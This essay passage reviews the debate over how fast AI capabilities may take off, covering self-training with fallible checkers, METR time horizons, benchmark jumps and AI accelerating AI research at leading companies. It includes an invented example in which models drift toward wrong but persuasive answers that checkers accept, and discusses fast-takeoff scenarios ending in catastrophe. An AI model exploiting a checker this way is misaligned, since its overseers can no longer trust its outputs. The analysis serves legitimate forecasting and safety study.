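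He considers Pope's two exceptions very similar to what culture did for humans. He compares AIs that improve AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that gather their own training data to parents and schools preparing lessons for children. Pope accepts a moderate similarity in the second case but little in the first, because people could never redesign their own brains. Pope adds that a fast takeoff isn't a sharp left turn unless existing safety methods also fail. The two disagree less about the speed of takeoff itself than the tone of their dispute suggests.

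### Mathematicians in a locked room

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, raised a different problem in the discussion under Pope's essay. He argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or an outside teacher. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, improved in a similar way by playing board games against itself, and it passed the best human players within days. Language models of 2023 could not do this, and Byrnes proposed that the first to do it reliably might cause a fast takeoff. Another participant agreed that the ability was missing but saw no reason for it to arrive more abruptly than other improvements, because existing methods were inefficient in many ways.

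Pope answered that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at judging answers than at producing them. He later described the procedure in his reply to Mowshowitz. The model writes many answers, and a checker (a person, a program or another model) picks out the good ones. Developers train the model on those and repeat the process. The model can keep improving as long as the checker's scores match real quality. They do in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in formal proofs, which software can verify. In most fields the scores eventually stop matching quality, and the model stops improving.

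In an invented example, a model starts with 20 per cent of its answers right, 70 per cent plainly wrong, and 10 per cent wrong but persuasive. The checker accepts 90 per cent of the right answers, 10 per cent of the plainly wrong ones and 95 per cent of the persuasive ones. After each round of training, the model's answers have the same mix as the ones the checker accepted.

| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong but persuasive |
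|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 63% | under 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The model improves for three rounds and then slowly gets worse, while the checker accepts an ever larger share of its answers.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that people avoid this problem because their judgement also improves. Mathematicians developed their subject for centuries without proof-checking software, and those who thought hard about it got better at sensing which ideas were sound. In the example, the checker would gradually learn to recognise persuasive mistakes.

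Byrnes divides progress into generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on them without limit. He thinks Pope explains only the transmission. Selection can rely on new outside evidence or on a sense of whether an idea is coherent. Pope treats evidence as the bottleneck in his second exception, in which AIs gather data for themselves. Byrnes objects that scientists with similar laboratories differ enormously in how much they discover, because deciding which experiment to run and what the result means takes judgement.

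He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, and he compares the genome to the code that sets up a training run. Both specify how a system learns but leave most of what it learns to experience. The human genome holds about six billion bits of information, too few to set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. In this comparison, evolution corresponds at most to the researchers' search for better code.

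Byrnes replaces the usual comparison with a story about a minor goddess called Ev, who designs the human brain's learning rules and basic drives 100,000 years ago, tests them on a few groups in Africa, and leaves. She returns in 2025 to find nuclear weapons, contraception and video games, although people have much the same brains as before and nobody from outside has given them larger ones or better lessons. Language models, by contrast, had been improving because human developers kept supplying new data, larger networks and better training. Even AIs that designed better AIs would not have the ability Byrnes means, because that would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer children, and people reached the Moon without doing that.

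He believes AI will acquire this open-ended, self-directed learning, and he calls that transition the sharp left turn. He would bet that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. His own story gives little reason to expect anything faster. Ev's humans could already generate, select and accumulate ideas for nearly 90,000 years before they began farming. If the same ability transforms the world quickly in AI, the speed will come from fast computers and large numbers of copies, which we can learn nothing about from the human record.

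### AI systems of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model had all three abilities to any significant degree, though he joked that his information might already be out of date. Developers have since made progress on each ability.

The most important change was *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model on problems whose answers a program could check, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This is the procedure Pope described, and the gains stay in the network's settings.

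Such training appears somewhat wasteful, as evolution is, but much less so. A model may write 10,000 words of reasoning about a problem, after which the developers adjust its settings and discard the text. That is a mismatch of thousands to one, far smaller than evolution's billion to one. The adjustment also draws on every word of the successful attempts, whereas an animal's genome records nothing of what the animal learned. The next attempt then starts from the improved network rather than an untrained one.

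The result fits Pope's argument less well in another respect. By DeepSeek's figures, this stage took less than 5 per cent of the computing time spent on the original model. That model evidently had most of the mathematical knowledge already, and a relatively small amount of a new form of training made it usable. This is an overhang of the kind Kulveit suspected, though far smaller than the one Pope attributes to evolution.

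AI has gone furthest in mathematics. Byrnes observed in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Software can check a finished proof, so part of the selection came from outside the agents. But a proof checker can't show which unfinished ideas are worth pursuing, so a search that long must have relied on judgement of the sort Byrnes had in mind, at least within mathematics.

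Agents also build on one another's work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and stores the best ones as starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 steps, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by about 1 per cent. This speedup is a small instance of Pope's first exception. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

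Memory between conversations has improved less than it may seem. ChatGPT can now save notes about a user and consult earlier conversations, so it would often pass the test that GPT-4 failed. But it does this by adding old text to the network's input, without changing the network. A person who understands something new thinks differently afterwards, even without looking at her notes. An AI's discoveries mostly reach its successors when developers include them in the next round of training, so people still control much of how AI knowledge accumulates.

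Progress is also uneven across subjects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Pope's account of self-training predicts this. So far, the transition that Byrnes describes has been spreading for about two years from the fields with the best ways to check results, which is quick but not a single jump. A model whose judgement became reliable in every field at once could still produce such a jump, and the success in mathematics makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

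The authors disagree about takeoff partly because they match the parts of the human story to different parts of AI.

| Author | Evolution and the genome | Learning within a lifetime | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | The training that produces an AI | What the trained AI works out beyond its training | No separate counterpart |
| Pope | Searching for better designs and training settings, which uses little of the compute | One large training run, whose results the network keeps | Better training data, which AIs may increasingly produce themselves |
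| Kulveit | The training process, as a reasonably good metaphor | A learning process that arises inside the trained network | Unknown, because nobody knows what set human culture off |
| Mowshowitz | Training, without requiring an exact match | No exact counterpart needed | AIs improving AI research and preparing training data |
| Byrnes | Programmers and the code they write | Training, which in future AIs would never stop | AIs making and building on discoveries without human help |

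## Whether AI developers overlook simple, powerful changes

In forecasting gradual progress, Christiano assumes that AI developers, who search for anything that makes their systems more useful, will find big improvements early, while each still helps only a little. He would be wrong if developers, like evolution, could leave a simple and powerful change unused for years and then stumble on it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every such change to their AIs.

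### How a field can miss things

Researchers may fail to think of a good idea, or think of it and dismiss it. Ngo's example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks cannot compute some elementary functions. Networks with more layers can, but much of the field lost interest in all neural networks for over a decade. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could help chimpanzees enormously. Developers do have humans as an example of what to aim for, but so far they have learned little from this example about how intelligence works.

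Finding a neglected idea doesn't necessarily cause a jump. Ngo thinks the effect depends on how ideas combine with compute. Sometimes one can replace the other. For example, a chess programmer can write in rules about good pawn positions or let the program search more moves instead. Steady growth in compute then smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. In other cases, an idea is a better way to use compute, and its effect grows with the amount of compute available. Ngo tentatively guesses that AI has moved from the first situation towards the second, as researchers have stopped trying to write human knowledge into their programs by hand.

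A discovery can matter more if it comes late, as in this invented example. Available compute, *C*, grows tenfold a year. Performance is *C*^0.3 with the old method and *C*^0.5 with a new one, so it doubles each year under the old method.

| Compute at the time of discovery | Old method | New method | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 63 | 1,000 | 4 |
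| 100 million | 251 | 10,000 | 5.3 |

The longer the new method goes unnoticed, the bigger the jump. But an idea that only made each computer ten times as effective would add one year of progress no matter when someone found it. Ngo's worry therefore applies mainly to ideas that change how performance grows with compute.

Image recognition provides a real example of an old idea succeeding on new hardware. Researchers had known how to train networks with several layers since the 1980s. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards, cut the winning error rate in the annual ImageNet contest from about 26 per cent to about 15. The rate had fallen by only two or three points the year before, so AlexNet made roughly four years of progress at once. The jump was real, but the four-year estimate is based on a single year's trend.

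Another reason for Ngo's doubt is that gradient descent does most of the detailed design of an AI. Developers understand little of what it produces, so they have poor intuitions about which high-level changes would help. They may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, a problem Ngo calls *capabilities misspecification*. They might train an AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, and so make the same kind of mistake as evolution even though they want a useful system. Christiano argues that this happens to single networks but not to the whole field. Ngo replies that one could say the same of failures to make AI do what people intend, yet many researchers expect those to get worse.

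Recent evidence supports part of this worry. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has favoured mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, over judgement. If someone found a good way to train judgement directly, progress there could be rapid. So far, progress looks gradual. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

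### Jumps in older technologies

Christiano's best evidence that neglected ideas seldom cause jumps comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts examined nearly forty measures of progress, such as ship size, bridge span and the speed of transatlantic travel. It extended each earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared new records with it. It found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to at least one measure, and dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb, and a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

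A typical technology in a typical decade would have a much lower chance of a large jump than ten in about forty histories suggests, because AI Impacts had looked partly for cases that people suspected of containing a jump, and many of the histories cover a century or more. Some of the jumps also involved measures that few customers cared about. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far bigger than any earlier ship and lost its owners a fortune. Since Christiano's claim is about usefulness, a jump in size is weak evidence against it.

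Whether the atomic bomb counts as a discontinuous advance depends on the measure. In energy released per kilogram of explosive, it made a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though the cost data are weak.

Ngo doubts that most of these technologies resemble AI closely enough. He would rather study fields that depend directly on a resource that is getting exponentially cheaper, such as the parts of biology that rely on DNA sequencing. He also gives a reason to side with Christiano. An AI with serious gaps in its abilities can still earn money because people can do what it can't, whereas an animal with serious gaps dies.

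In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether heavy investment prevents jumps in progress. Christiano thought AlphaGo had broken the trend in Go because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. He expected few easy gains to remain once an industry had spent trillions on research. Yudkowsky replied that the money may go to the wrong projects. Governments spent heavily on military research before the first nuclear reactor, and industry spent heavily on transport before the Wright brothers flew, but neither had paid many people to work on the decisive prototype. He argued that trillions of dollars spent on AI would likewise not guarantee much funding for a strange project at the edge of the field.

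### A new kind of AI

Byrnes describes such a project in *Foom and Doom* (2025). He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out, and that AI based on it will eventually overtake language models. He expects very little warning. He estimates that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that understands things much better and faster than people in nearly every field, will take zero to 30 person-years of research after such an AI first does something impressive that language models can't. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which crossing a similar gap takes millions of person-years.

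One of Byrnes's reasons is that language models become useful early because they imitate people. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would be nearly useless until it had worked out most of it. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from nothing, took a long time to play as well as a skilled human, and then soon played far better. He also argues that nothing obvious would slow the last stage, because once researchers understood the cortex in outline, they could get any missing details from some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

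Byrnes accepts that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for years after it becomes possible. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a baseball bat introduced in 2025 with its thickest part moved closer to the hands, and perhaps the nuclear chain reaction.

In a detailed reply under the essay, a critic argues that a weaker version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models, making it part of the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help, because a clever person who hears a colleague say something odd asks what it means, and a built-in habit of repeating it would only get in the way. The critic answers that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers would find some way to use human data if it brought results sooner.

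Another participant uses evolution to argue for gradual progress. Evolution works by small local steps, so it could have built the brain's learning method only from parts that were useful when they appeared. If there are about twenty such parts, researchers might find a few, build a moderately capable AI, and then need a long time to find the rest. A third participant objects that researchers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was added. Even if every part was useful, one might supply most of the value.

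The critic's most specific argument concerns compute. AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, improved from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. From this and other evidence, the critic estimates that a tenfold increase in compute added two to four standard deviations of ability, measured among human Go players. For AI in general, the critic expects the same increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations once AI matches the best humans. The table shows these rates for an AI that starts two standard deviations above the median player and ends 7.5 above, about three above the best human, if compute grows fourfold a year.

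| Standard deviations gained from ten times the compute | Additional compute needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 2.3 |
| 2 | 560 times | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 7.6 |

The critic rounds the range for Go to between 30 and 300 times. At any of these rates, people could watch the new AI pass through the human range, unless a company already had enough idle computers to supply the increase at once. The critic thinks the first version would need enormous computers anyway, because early methods are inefficient.

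Go may be a poor guide, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and compute isn't the only way to improve an AI. Even so, the critic's estimates imply that Byrnes's prediction requires either ability that rises much faster with compute than it did in Go, or a last-moment discovery that greatly reduces the compute needed. He gives reasons why either might happen, but he has no precedent in AI nearly as large as the jump he predicts.

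### Coding tools since 2021

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, OpenAI had recently released Codex, a model that writes code. Christiano called it almost useless. He predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. He guessed that their revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

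Starting from $10 million in 2021, Christiano's rule gives $80 million in 2024 and $160 million in 2025. The industry's actual revenue was much higher. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub reportedly had revenue of at least $200 million a year at the time of the purchase. In November 2025, two newer products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, each reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue was above $2.5 billion by February 2026.

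Christiano was right that assistants would start out weak and improve through many versions, but he badly underestimated how steeply their revenue would rise. The industry's revenue has risen steeply without an obvious break, though a single product's can look like a jump. Claude Code's reached $1 billion about six months after its general release. A new product can take over customers who already pay for older ones, so its sales can jump without a jump in the underlying technology. Yudkowsky also pointed out in 2021 that competition may keep a company's earnings well below the value of what it provides.

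The outcome is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had allowed for so many possibilities that hardly any result could have counted strongly against him. He had said, for example, that he could imagine a "super Codex" existing ten years later in a world without general AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano later made a more definite bet, described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. If the bet is a fair test of the two views, this result should at least double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had thought it at least twice as likely. But an AI can reach that score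 earlier than expected without a sudden jump in ability.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the AI completes half the time. The growth rates below come from different authors and partly from different sets of tasks.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
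|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first row is from METR (2026). The next two are from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They did, and progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay, attributed the faster pace to that expansion and expected it to fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. The last row, from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, shows that the faster pace had not faded by November, by which time OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra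 could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The closest thing to a jump in this record came early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken almost nine months, so the new model was about six months ahead of the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would be almost no improvement over Opus 4.5.

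The method of measurement affects the length of METR's time horizons more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The human times are most uncertain for long tasks. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

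The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with task length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a steady rate would seem to leap through the two-to-30-minute range if one measured its progress by task length, but not by difficulty.

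AI systems seem to handle much shorter tasks inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark-based forecast with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In the forecast, the best systems have a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, meaning that they complete tasks of that length 80 per cent of the time. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is partly unfair, since benchmark tasks have known solutions and some tasks that employees assign may be impossible. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecast implied. In METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities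 as increasingly hard to measure.

### From 5 per cent to 97.6

Few benchmark scores seem to have risen as sharply as those on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026.

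Percentages exaggerate how sudden such a change is, because they can't fall below zero or rise above 100. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead. For a success rate *p*, this is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A score of 5 per cent is −2.9 on this scale, and 97.6 per cent is 3.7. If an AI rose between them at a constant rate over 14 months, its score would be 18 per cent after three months, 48 after six, 79 after nine and 94 after twelve. Over half of the gain in percentage points would come between the third month and the ninth, even though the underlying rate stayed the same. The actual record had reached 19 per cent by late 2025 and 31 per cent in January 2026, so progress was probably somewhat faster in the later months. This looks like very fast progress across several models rather than one leap, though the revision makes it hard to compare the first and last scores exactly.

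The debate over language models raised the same difficulty earlier. In comments collected in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from perplexity when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky complained that people point to smooth progress in perplexity and then promise smooth progress in abilities when nobody knows how the two are related. Christiano answered that he was equally willing to forecast gradual change in money, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky preferred.

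That was a fair offer, and the record since then mostly supports it. Revenue and task length are much closer to what people care about than perplexity is, and they have risen steeply through many intermediate values. The forecasts are less reassuring, because they were so often too low that a person who relied on them would have had less warning than the smooth curves suggest in hindsight.

### When AI speeds up AI research

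Epoch AI also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In December 2025 it reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The trend became steeper, but the score did not suddenly jump.

Progress at Anthropic may since have sped up again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured on an internal version of Epoch's index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and a baseline that starts in March 2024. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D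 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

If AI progress runs at twice its old rate for a year, capability ends up one year ahead of the old trend. But that lead builds up gradually, and people can observe it as it grows.

Cotra argues that the doubling hides a much bigger change in how fast researchers work. Suppose capability grows at a rate *c* from additional compute and *s* from better software. If the total rate doubles while *c* stays the same, software progress has to become *m* times as fast, where

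*c* + *ms* = 2(*c* + *s*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

*m* is 3 if compute and software contributed equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Software progress needs researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, its speed is proportional to the square root of their product, so making it three times as fast with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

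The same year at the same company can therefore appear as a tenfold change in research labour or a twofold change in capability. Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumed model, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

The investigation also bears on a prediction Christiano made in 2021. He expected that AI would at some point double the whole field's rate of progress, that another doubling might take six months, and that the next might take three. He expected the rate of progress to change fairly quickly around the time AI began contributing more than people. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could usefully define such an intermediate stage, and could imagine a powerful prototype arriving before AI had automated much research. If METR is right about Anthropic, one leading company has reached something close to the stage Christiano described. Christiano had also considered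 a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds, but the leading companies are already using it.

### An economy that has hardly noticed

World output shows none of this acceleration. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund expected growth of 3.2 per cent for that year and 3.1 per cent for 2026, which is normal for recent decades. At 3.2 per cent a year, output doubles in about 22 years. By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

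So the measure Christiano chose for his test has changed least. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's abilities from showing up in economic figures for a long time. It doesn't refute Christiano, who never said growth should have accelerated by 2026. But there may not be much time left for his prediction to come true. Cotra calculates that if AI's effect on research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If output then doubled within a year soon afterwards, a four-year doubling could not have been completed first. The takeoff would count as fast on Christiano's test, even though capability had followed a smooth, steepening curve.

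### What would change their minds

Steady progress is weak evidence against a later jump, because both sides expected it. Alexander says that Christiano thinks everything will grow at a steady rate, while Yudkowsky thinks everything will grow at a steady rate until everyone suddenly dies, and that the two worlds look the same until then.

The absence of a jump so far is some evidence against one, since a jump could have come already. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. If a jump that was going to happen had a 30 per cent chance of happening by now, its absence would lower that estimate to about 26 per cent. Someone who thinks a jump was never likely before some distant threshold should hardly change their estimate.

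Alexander still thinks the burden of proof falls on Yudkowsky. A traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs a reason to believe that a huge cliff lies just out of sight, even if she has passed a few small ones. This comparison works only if future AI progress resembles past progress. Yudkowsky doubts that it will, because he expects AI to do more and more of the research itself. The acceleration at Anthropic makes his reason stronger than it was in 2021, but it doesn't show whether progress will jump abruptly or speed up continuously.

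Christiano said in 2021 that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if products earning $100 billion a year sometimes came from nowhere, as he thought they should if an AI that came from nowhere could end the world. He would also do so if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because such a sudden increase could leave large, easy gains for whoever found them first.

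Christiano also proposed that growth of 10 per cent in world output within a year would count in his favour. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of what Christiano forecast, but added that his own view did not rule it out. Yudkowsky had more trouble naming an early sign that he himself was right. Christiano asked whether the graphs that relate a model's size to its performance would look unusual as AI reached the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive technology might not bring great improvement on standard benchmarks at first, and might improve much faster on tasks that few people were paying attention to.

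Byrnes's prediction would be easier to test once an AI unlike today's language models did something impressive that those models could not. His estimate of 30 person-years would be wrong if thousands of researchers then needed several years to make that AI superhuman, and Christiano's estimate would be wrong if a small team did it within months.
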